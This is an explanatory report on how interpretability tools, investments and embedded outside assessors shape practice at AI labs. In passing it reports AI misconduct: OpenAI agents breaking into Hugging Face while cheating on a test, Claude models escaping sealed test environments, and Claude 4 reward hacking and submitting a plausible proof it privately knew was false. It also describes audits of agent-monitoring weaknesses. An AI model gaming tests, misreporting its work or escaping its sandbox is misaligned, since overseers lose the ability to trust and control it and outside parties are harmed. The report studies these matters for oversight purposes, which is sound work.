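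Ball reports that Cammarata had come away from his earlier work pessimistic about the field, so he didn't simply carry his optimism from OpenAI to Goodfire. According to the essay, months of studying neurons brought him back to "an old hope" of understanding networks directly. He seems to have changed his mind because of what he found at Goodfire, though someone without that old hope might not have looked.

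### The offer to buy Goodfire

The talks The Information reported between OpenAI's leaders and Goodfire took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating security breaches that its own AI had caused. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another business deal.

That price was over four times investors' February valuation of Goodfire, but the companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly expected the company to do better by staying independent. This reason is plausible, but it's also what a company would want future customers and investors to hear. Disagreement over terms or doubts at OpenAI may also have contributed. On November 16, OpenAI instead signed an agreement for Goodfire's researchers to work inside OpenAI.

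The size of the offer is hard to explain if OpenAI only wanted a training technique. Earlier in the year, Nanda had argued that a lab wouldn't pay Goodfire much more than it would cost to rediscover the technique. He doubted the price would exceed $25 million. He thought that only the lab could adapt the technique to its own models and systems, and that it would learn enough by doing so to continue without Goodfire. He wondered whether a lab might buy the company for its staff.

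OpenAI's reported figure was at least 200 times Nanda's estimate. OpenAI may have wanted the whole team, its software, or quick help during an emergency, and may also have wanted to keep these from competitors. No published account breaks down the price. If OpenAI mainly wanted the staff, the purchase would have been the largest movement of interpretability researchers into a lab so far, though it would also have been a product deal.

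### Did an old colleague open the door?

The Information reported that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An old relationship may have led to the offer, but nobody has reported that Cammarata introduced the two companies or took part in the negotiations.

Roon's reaction to the essay is better evidence of a lasting relationship. Roon wrote that Cammarata had told him about some breakthroughs and undersold them. So news of Goodfire's research reached someone at OpenAI through a personal conversation, apparently before the essay came out. Patent studies can only infer this kind of contact from citations. Still, Roon isn't known to have had any role in the talks, and one employee's early knowledge of a result doesn't change how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

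OpenAI also urgently needed to explain its security breaches, and Goodfire was one of very few companies that specialized in this kind of explanation. OpenAI would probably have called Goodfire even if Cammarata had spent his whole career at a university. The quality of Cammarata's work could also have caught Altman's attention even if the two hadn't known each other. Their old connection may still have affected whom Altman wanted to talk to, or how much he trusted what he heard.

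Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists OpenAI's partners in November as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a link to OpenAI through someone's career. Cammarata went to Goodfire and Neil Chowdhury to Transluce. William Saunders, who helped write OpenAI's paper on describing neurons, was later at METR, and Balesni had gone from Apollo to OpenAI. Ties between old colleagues may explain the choice, but the field is so small that OpenAI would have had trouble choosing four qualified organizations without such links.

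A startup can find customers without relying on former colleagues. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a couple of Goodfire's early major customers discovered the company when McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam appeared on the podcast in August 2024.

### Anthropic's $1 million

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire created a relationship between the two companies without any known staff movement between them. Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup, according to IT之家. Cammarata had written the 2020 paper on image models with Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, but there is no evidence that this connection led to the investment.

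Anthropic's $1 million can't have bought it much control. Goodfire must have been worth more than $50 million after raising that much in the round, so Anthropic's share would have been less than 2%. Goodfire's announcement of its next round, in February 2026, doesn't list Anthropic among the investors, though the list is incomplete.

Investing in Goodfire didn't tie the company to Anthropic. Within about 19 months of the investment, Goodfire had discussed a sale to OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, and agreed to send researchers there. An investor may still get early news, or an easier introduction when it wants to hire or collaborate, and Anthropic could have received either without any public sign.

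## What have outside products and publications changed in labs without anyone changing jobs?

Transluce released Docent, software for analyzing what AI agents write and do, in March 2025. By May, Anthropic had used it to review Claude 4's behavior during training. No public record shows anyone moving from Transluce to Anthropic, so this case supports the rival explanation that products and publications can affect lab practice without staff movement. There is much less evidence that Goodfire's products, Ember and Silico, have affected lab practice. Both work on a model's internals, which labs have good reasons to protect and can already study themselves.

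### How Ember, Silico and Docent work

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024. It used sparse autoencoders to show which features were active in a model, and let people strengthen or weaken those features to change what the model wrote. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* why too little steering in the Ember demo did nothing and too much produced gibberish.

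Silico, the newer product, began as Goodfire's internal research tool. A user asks a question about a model, and AI agents propose explanations, run experiments and return results with code that the user can check. Silico can also run a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. A $1,000 monthly subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week.

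*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Docent as a way to find unexpected behavior in minutes. The tool works only with text. The user uploads transcripts of an agent's runs and selects some with a query, such as all the failures on one task. A language model then reads each selected transcript and answers a question about it.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Access it needs |
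|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | A prompt and a choice of features to strengthen or weaken | The active features and the altered answer | The model's weights and an autoencoder for that model |
| Silico | A model and a research question | Experiments and results, sometimes an edited model | The model's weights, GPUs and often training data |
| Docent | Transcripts | Patterns of behavior, with examples | Text |

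WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of reliably strange chatbot answers, includes a case in which someone asks whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home, since everyone else has had eight. Models consistently say yes. Anyone can find this mistake by reading the answers, but a Goodfire researcher needed access to a model's internals to find the cause. The researcher traced it to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Strengthening the neuron fixed the answer, apparently without side effects.

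Sometimes there are too many transcripts for people to read. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that outside investigators of a hack by OpenAI's agents had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns of a similar problem, that coding agents may misread data or pick examples that fit a misleading story. To address this, Docent now has the agent write its analysis as a series of steps, each of which a person can check.

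### Why a lab would rather share text

Internal activity takes up far more space than text. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models for which Goodfire released autoencoders, has 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a full record takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

A transcript of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, but a record of the model's internal activity across all 80 layers would fill about 13 gigabytes, more than 300,000 times as much. Researchers can record just one layer, but that record is still thousands of times larger than the text, so the tool usually has to run next to the model.

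To use Goodfire's Silico on Claude, Anthropic would have to give Goodfire the model's weights or install Goodfire's software on the computers that hold them. Either is a security problem, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Goodfire has tried to make this easier. Verdantix describes an enterprise version of Silico that runs on a customer's own infrastructure, and Goodfire announced in May 2026 that it had passed a SOC 2 audit, a common check of a company's security controls. But Silico's agents run only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind would have to let a competitor's model examine its own.

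Tools that examine a model's internals also need more work with every new model. An autoencoder trained on Llama won't work on Claude, because the two models represent concepts in different directions. A lab that releases models every few months would need new autoencoders each time, while Docent can analyze each new model's transcripts in the same way.

Silico's ability to handle huge models isn't much of a selling point to Anthropic either. Balsam says that when Goodfire built its tools for studying models with more than a trillion parameters, Anthropic could definitely do the same, and perhaps a couple of other places could too. Price is not the obstacle, since $12,000 a year is trivial for a frontier lab.

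Transcripts are sensitive too, because those from training can reveal which tasks a lab trains on and what its unreleased models can do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes access to models' raw written reasoning in what it calls "privileged access". But a lab can choose a sample of transcripts and remove some of the secrets, which is hard to do with weights.

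### Docent and Claude 4

The best-documented use of these products at a lab is in the Claude 4 system card, the safety document released with the model. Anthropic used Docent and its own tool, Clio, to review a sample of the model's behavior from several stages of training. It found reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. It also found that it had accidentally given the model some impossible tasks, and that the model had noticed at least one of them without admitting it.

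In that example, the task was to prove that for all real numbers x, y and z

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

If all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0, so the statement is false. Claude found this counterexample in its private reasoning and concluded that no proof existed. It then submitted a plausible-looking proof anyway and didn't mention the problem.

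A lab that learns that some of its tasks are faulty can repair them, which matters because they might otherwise teach the model to bluff. Anthropic didn't report whether it repaired them or which tool found which problem, so Clio might have found them all.

Anthropic was also examining training text automatically before Docent existed. It had run classifiers over the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a month before Docent, wrote during training. It did the same for Claude Opus 4, and the share of outputs flagged as deceptive fell from 0.37% to 0.15%. Docent probably contributed a more open-ended search, because a classifier counts only behavior that somebody has already defined.

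Docent's effect on the release itself is even less certain. Nothing in the document suggests that Anthropic would have decided differently without it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4's concerning behavior did not amount to a major new risk, and it had many other sources of evidence, including over 100 formal reports of problems from employees and 414 simulated conversations between its own auditing agents and the final model.

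Still, this assessment included an outside tool for reading text before it included most of Anthropic's tools for reading model internals. Anthropic called the assessment a pilot and said it left out most of the mechanistic interpretability tools it expected to become important later. If Anthropic's own researchers' tools weren't ready, Goodfire had little chance of selling the company similar ones that month.

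Anthropic also brought in outside methods by contract, hiring Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo largely used methods from its own earlier papers, one of them led by Mikita Balesni, and advised against deploying that version at all. Anthropic replied that the findings mostly matched what its own staff had already seen, and that much of the behavior came from the model following harmful instructions too readily, a flaw it had since reduced. Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final version. Balesni later worked at OpenAI, but Apollo used his method on an Anthropic model without his taking a job at Anthropic.

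### Grading the other claims

| Reported use | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Docent in the review of Claude 4 | Anthropic's system card | Use in a release assessment, with no known effect on the decision |
| Neuronpedia in Anthropic's free circuit-tracing tool | Anthropic's announcement | Use in research |
| Transluce's tools at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Terms of a six-week pilot | Trial |
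| Docent at Google DeepMind | Transluce's list of users | Vendor's claim |
| Docent on OpenAI's Codex models | Transluce's own analysis | No use by the lab |
| Ember or Silico at Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Goodfire names other users | No documented use |

Vendors' descriptions can make a tool seem more influential than it was. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* says the software helped "align Claude 4" and debug a decline in performance between two versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. But Anthropic reported only that it had used Docent to review behavior.

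The second is Transluce's own work rather than use by OpenAI, as *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) shows. GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on a public test of computer tasks, and 11.4 points below when Transluce reran the test. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The models were not told about the time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. These findings would be useful to OpenAI, but there is no sign that anyone there acted on them.

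When Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, it promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers", according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution names only users of Goodfire's platform, Silico, that are smaller than the frontier labs: the AI companies Baseten and Prime Intellect, and Cameron Berg, who studies whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. OpenAI may see more of the platform now that Goodfire's researchers are going to work there.

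The short list is weak evidence that labs don't use these products. Labs seldom disclose their internal software, and contracts may forbid suppliers from naming them. Docent got only a brief mention in a very long system card, and other system cards may contain similar mentions. An engineer who spends an afternoon with a free tool and uses it to find a bug will probably never tell anyone outside the lab.

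### Neuronpedia and the free tools

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a model's features or trace its circuits in a browser. Johnny Lin leads it at Decode Research, an outside organization. In 2025, Anthropic released free code for circuit tracing, written by two members of its Fellows Program, and Decode built the version that runs on Neuronpedia. The graphs for Gemma, Google's downloadable model, relied on transcoders from a Google DeepMind project. The tool combined work by two competing labs and an outside group without anyone having to change employers.

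Most of the large free releases come from the labs. Neuronpedia hosts two sets of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, two projects by Anthropic fellows and an OpenAI project on models built to have simpler circuits. According to Axios, Google DeepMind's December 2025 release was then the largest open set of interpretability tools. Goodfire released its autoencoders for two Llama models in January 2025. Lab researchers could have used them for experiments, but the autoencoders are not known to have changed any lab's work on its own models.

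Outside groups sometimes improve what the labs give away. Anthropic's method could explain what a model's neurons contributed to an answer, but it had no similar account of attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China, added one, and Neuronpedia now draws graphs that combine the two for a small Qwen model. There is no public sign yet that Anthropic has adopted this extension for Claude, which would be a good example of outside research coming back into a lab.

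The 2025 joint study of circuit tracing by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could also have influenced the labs. Even if the outsiders invent nothing, a lab learns from such a study whether its method works on models that other people chose and with code that other people wrote. But a shared publication does not show that a lab changed its practice, and no later change at Anthropic or Google DeepMind is traceable to this one.

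Linear probes are the best candidate for a published method that labs use every day. Balsam says that almost every frontier lab uses them to guard its models, with the possible exception of OpenAI. He also says Anthropic uses probes to decide when to send a request to a less capable Claude model. He doesn't work at these labs and may have details wrong, but if he is right, a simple and well-known technique has affected lab practice more than any interpretability product has. It is hard to say how much credit outside researchers deserve, since the labs have also done plenty of work on probes.

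### Labs can build their own

A lab doesn't need to buy a good tool if it can read how the tool works. Balsam says that Goodfire has published nearly all of its research, so its papers compete with its product. He also says that coding agents let his team do in days what used to take much longer, and engineers at the labs have the same advantage. A lab might have a rough version of a tool within a week of reading about it.

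Building a supplier's idea into a lab's internal software would hide the supplier's influence, because such software doesn't usually come with acknowledgments and the lab has no reason to announce where it got the idea. With sparse autoencoders, the outside contribution is on record because an Anthropic paper credited it.

Something like this may have happened to Docent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is from April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of its alignment chapters, an automated system at Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from late in training and checked them for features related to reward hacking, deception, distress and the model's awareness of being tested. This overlaps with what Anthropic had used Docent for a year earlier.

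But Anthropic had plenty of reasons of its own to build this system. It had worked on autoencoders since 2023 and published a paper on Clio before Docent came out. It had also built an auditing agent, which later held thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. The new system reads internal activity, which Docent can't do. The two tools suit different jobs, so Anthropic may still use both.

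If labs often rebuild outside tools, the few documented uses understate the influence of products and publications, though nobody knows by how much.

### Friends of the supplier

A lab may also try a product because somebody there already knows the people who made it. Donations from Anthropic employees made up nearly a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and one of those donors might have recommended its product Docent. Personal contact would then be part of the explanation, but hiring still would not. Some employees may also have donated after seeing that the software was useful. The dates of the donations aren't public.

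Goodfire seems to have had even better connections. Anthropic invested in it, and The Cognitive Revolution lists Anthropic's Chris Olah as a Goodfire adviser. Yet Transluce's product is the one with a documented role in a Claude release. One example on each side is weak evidence, but it suggests that connections weren't enough when it was difficult to put an outside company's software next to Claude's weights and Anthropic's own team had already met the need.

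Publications also depend on people knowing each other. Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda were both core contributors to the joint circuits study, McGrath for Goodfire and Nanda for McGrath's old team at Google DeepMind. The organizations might have worked together anyway, since Anthropic wanted others to use its code, but a shared background probably made it easier to agree on what to test.

Silico is partly an attempt to sell labs expertise they would otherwise have to hire. Balsam says that Goodfire's researchers wrote all of its prompts and tools by hand so that its agents would ask good questions and choose good experiments. In effect, they tried to write down their tacit knowledge. Users tell him that Silico has better research judgment than other tools, but he admits that Goodfire still needs ways to measure this. Their praise is also weak evidence because satisfied customers would be expected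 to say this to the seller.

He doesn't expect the software to replace Goodfire's people. The company has made seven-figure deals in which its researchers work closely with a customer, and he plans to continue them because skilled people get more out of research agents than others. If he's right, a lab that bought Silico would get the most from it with a few of Goodfire's researchers on site.

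## What happens when outside researchers work inside a lab without joining it?

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work inside a lab for a set time while still employed elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, two of them found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those weaknesses. In November, Goodfire and Transluce also agreed to send people to OpenAI, but it is too early to know whether their work has changed anything there.

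Embedding an outside researcher in a lab falls between buying a tool and hiring someone. A lab that buys Silico gets the knowledge Goodfire's researchers managed to build into it. If the lab hires one of those researchers, it also gets her judgment, and Goodfire loses her. An embedded researcher can bring that judgment to the lab for a few weeks or months and then return to Goodfire. She also keeps some independence, because the lab can't promote or fire her.

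### Why the labs promised it

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models escaped test environments that were meant to be sealed and got into other organizations' real systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

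Outside researchers had little time on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, first got two days at OpenAI. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That allowed at most 18 person-days of work on an incident with far more records than they could read themselves.

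OpenAI had worked with outside testers since GPT-4, but usually on narrower terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers got early versions of models and some could read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI offered to pay all of them and reviewed their work before they could publish it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into the labs. Sam Altman then promised on September 12 that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on independent assessment. By September 22, OpenAI had published four areas for outsiders to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these principles, the company should have time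 to fix problems before assessors publish them.

A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the lab it assesses. Anthropic's first choice for the role, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

### What Goodfire and Transluce agreed to do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. The table compares the terms for Goodfire and Transluce with those for Apollo Research. The fourth, METR, will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

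| | Goodfire | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor and debug training runs, improve alignment | Review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Length | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Access | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including internal signals during training | A handful of models and their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems |
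| Payment | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| Approval of assessor's staff | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person | Unclear |
| Publication | Some findings as the work goes on | A report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Main audience | OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public |

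Mother Jones called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. IT之家 gives a little more detail from Goodfire's announcement, which calls the work "model forensics". Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to study what a model computes during training. They will look for known risks and for odd behavior that OpenAI's usual monitoring might miss, and OpenAI's researchers will use the results to make the model safer.

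Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's tests. If a model never cheats on a test for reward hacking, the model may not tend to cheat, or the test may not contain a useful shortcut. Transluce can look for cheating in transcripts from earlier training runs and run some of its own tests on the same models. If it finds cheating that OpenAI's test missed, the test needs to be improved.

Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. It can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of trade secrets and other private information. If Transluce objects to a restriction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the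 OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could leave a large gap in what the public learns. At least one of the models Transluce will study is internal-only, and labs often use such models for their own work before the public knows what they can do. The board committee will get the full report, so these findings could still affect OpenAI's practice, but outsiders wouldn't know the reasons for any changes.

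### What Anthropic and Google have done

Anthropic's most open arrangement is with METR. Six METR employees have computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

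Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

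METR has already published one result from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any private information, a much broader scope than the categories it listed in October. METR had the right to tell readers how much was missing.

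The report gave the public a better-informed opinion about Anthropic's research, but readers can only partly check it. The report isn't evidence that Anthropic changed how it trains or tests Claude.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face in early discussions. None of them specializes in interpretability, which fits Anthropic's habit of doing its own interpretability work. Google signed the White House accord, but no embedded assessment at Google DeepMind was publicly known by early December 2026.

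### Is it employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access to OpenAI isn't "employee-like". In October, METR had said that for experiments on unreleased models it would ideally want access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the code used in training. OpenAI offers its assessors some source code and training data, but only what it thinks each project needs.

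Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None of them could read its internal Slack messages. Von Arx told the US public radio network NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's reprint of the NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors who can't see what employees are worried about may not know what to ask.

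Apollo's terms show how formal these conversations can be. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, Apollo's researchers have to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

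Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Both are among the researchers OpenAI dismissed, so they may be harsher than other former employees, but they also saw these arrangements from the inside.

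Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. That is a serious omission for a program meant to reassure the public, because a company could have excellent tests and ignore their results when it wants to release a model. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would come closer to addressing this, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

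OpenAI replied that it has to start somewhere. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they will examine. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list.

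This is a reasonable defense of the November agreements as pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also shows that a lab can give outsiders more freedom without waiting for standards.

### Assessor or contractor?

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting help with interpretability. The role's published purpose supports his view, because OpenAI would want much the same help with its training runs from a supplier.

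If Goodfire's people help repair a training run, they can't easily judge it independently afterwards. Even if OpenAI pays Goodfire nothing, the experience could help Goodfire win OpenAI as a customer. Transluce has fewer incentives to please OpenAI, since it isn't taking payment and will report to the public and a board committee.

A contractor may have more influence on lab practice than an independent assessor does. If a Goodfire researcher finds that a model is learning to bluff, she can immediately tell the person who controls the training run. As an assessor, Transluce may have to persuade the staff responsible for a test that it is inadequate, when they may have a model to release the following week. Transluce could put pressure on them later with a public report, but only if OpenAI lets it publish enough to be convincing.

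Korbak's objection to auditors being "hired to do a specific job" therefore applies more to their independence than to their influence. Auditors with a specific job can change one part of a lab's work when a team there is eager for the results, but they are unlikely to discover a problem on another team that nobody has mentioned.

### What OpenAI could learn from its visitors

Visits can be enough to transfer tacit knowledge, as Collins found with the TEA laser. Suppose a Goodfire researcher and an OpenAI engineer investigate a strange signal in a training run together. She checks whether the detector is faulty, then looks at weak examples as well as strong ones, and drops an explanation that the engineer found convincing. He would learn the cause of the signal from a written report, but by working beside her he could also learn how to investigate others.

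How much of this happens depends on how long the visitors stay and whom they meet. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months, as much time as one employee would spend at OpenAI in two years. Transluce's visit will last six weeks, including the year-end holidays, and a new employee might still be learning their way around after that long. Transluce hasn't said how many people it will send, but even four would have only 24 person-weeks between them.

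Rules on whom assessors may talk to could also limit what the lab learns. If they may talk only to approved people, an engineer on another team can't easily ask one of them for advice over lunch. Without access to the lab's Slack, an assessor won't see questions there that she could have answered quickly. Anthropic's policy of treating METR's staff like colleagues should make such exchanges much easier. Goodfire may also have more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does, because Goodfire's job is to help the researchers there, but the rules on Goodfire's contacts aren't public.

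Goodfire's software could spread its know-how further than its staff can. If Goodfire's staff set up its platform on OpenAI's systems and teach a few engineers to use it, those engineers could keep using it after the staff leave. OpenAI would have learned from both the product and the people, without anyone changing employers.

### What the visitors could take home

Goodfire and Transluce could learn things at OpenAI that they can't learn from downloadable models. Goodfire could find out which of its methods work during a frontier training run and which are too slow or miss too much. Transluce could see which tests a lab relies on before releasing a model and how it handles confusing results. Both could then choose better research problems, even if they published nothing about OpenAI's models.

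AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could carry private information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This concern applies particularly to Goodfire, because it hopes to sell to several AI developers.

OpenAI's older contracts with outside testers suggest how it might protect its confidential information. In excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers agree to use confidential information only for their work for the company. Under one excerpt, most of these duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The embedded assessors' contracts may differ.

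A contract can stop a researcher from copying OpenAI's code, but it can't make her forget that a method failed on a very large model. If another customer proposes that method, she may steer the discussion elsewhere without revealing anything. Neither OpenAI nor the customer would be likely to notice.

The personal relationships may last longer than the technical knowledge. After the pilot, a Transluce researcher will know whom to contact about a test, and someone at OpenAI will know whether she gives sensible advice. Lasting ties of this kind may explain reverse transfer, and embedded work could create them without anyone changing jobs, although six weeks is a short time to form them.

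### Has an embedded assessment changed a lab yet?

The best evidence so far comes from the 2026 pilot, in which METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The two could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had to be escorted and use computers that stayed on the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and described them in a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary.

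CNA reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use. The two organizations hadn't verified the fixes. If OpenAI's account is accurate, outside researchers improved a lab's monitoring of its own AI without joining the lab or selling it anything.

OpenAI might have made the same repairs without the outside researchers. It was already expanding the monitoring system while they were there, and the Hugging Face breach was reason enough to look for faults. Its own engineers might have found the same faults a month later, though even a month could matter with agents that had just broken into another company. The pilot tested security and monitoring, so it is only indirect evidence about what interpretability researchers could achieve in the same position.

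OpenAI has previously published better evidence of outside influence. Before releasing gpt-oss, its downloadable model, it tried to estimate the worst a malicious user could do by retraining the model for biological or cyber attacks. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing this work and recommending improvements. OpenAI says it changed the retraining process in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Readers can therefore match specific recommendations to changes, but they have to take OpenAI's word that the recommendations caused them.

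A similar record after Transluce's pilot would be good evidence of influence. For instance, it might show that OpenAI added a test for a kind of manipulation after Transluce found that OpenAI had no test for it. If the next model's system card included results from the new test, that would show OpenAI was using it. Neither document could exist yet, because Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

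Goodfire's influence should be judged by what it adds to OpenAI's existing work. By the end of October, OpenAI's monitoring of its frontier training runs already included probes of the models' internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Those probes predate the arrival of Goodfire's researchers, so they aren't evidence of its influence. Better evidence would be that OpenAI stopped or altered a training run because Goodfire had found something the probes missed, or that OpenAI's own staff kept using Goodfire's methods after the visitors had gone.

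OpenAI might also start training models on internal signals, as Tom McGrath has urged, instead of using them only to monitor training. That would be a much larger and more disputed change. No such change at OpenAI is publicly known, and neither Goodfire nor Transluce had published findings from its embedded work by early December 2026.

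## What limits movement, and what does it cost the outside organizations?

In San Francisco, a researcher can move between OpenAI and Goodfire without waiting, as long as she leaves secret code and results behind. In London, her contract might bar her from joining a competitor for up to a year. Pay probably affects movement more than either rule. The chance of a well-paid job at a lab makes it harder for outside organizations to show that they assess the labs impartially.

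### Non-competes in California and London

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California law voids these agreements for employees, and since 2024 that has included agreements signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce are all in San Francisco, where this law applies. The US government tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the ban before it took effect.

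UK courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than it needs to. They seldom accept one longer than a year. A Conservative government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never enacted it. In November 2025, the Labour government began consulting on options including a complete ban.

Google DeepMind has used non-compete agreements in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that they lasted six months for some UK staff and a year for some senior researchers, and that Google kept paying them during that time. Google said it used the agreements selectively. Researchers who sit out a year can miss important changes in the field. Sparse autoencoders, for example, went from promising to doubtful in about that time.

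Two changes in US state law show how much non-competes affect mobility. In 1985, Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes as part of an antitrust reform, apparently without anyone noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce the agreements. The drop was larger among specialists in narrow technical fields. In 2015, Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the ban raised mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

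Interpretability researchers are narrow specialists, so non-competes may slow them more than most. But non-competes can't explain why nobody is known to have left Goodfire or Transluce for a lab, since both organizations are in California, where such agreements are generally unenforceable. They are more likely to delay people who leave Google DeepMind, and a non-compete might explain why John Jumper was not expected to start at Anthropic until 2027.

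### What a researcher may take with her

Two other limits apply in both places.

| Limit | What it restricts | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete agreement | Working for a competitor for a set time | Void for employees | Enforceable if reasonable |
| Confidentiality agreement | Using or revealing information covered by the contract | Enforceable, unless it is so broad that it works like a non-compete | Enforceable within limits |
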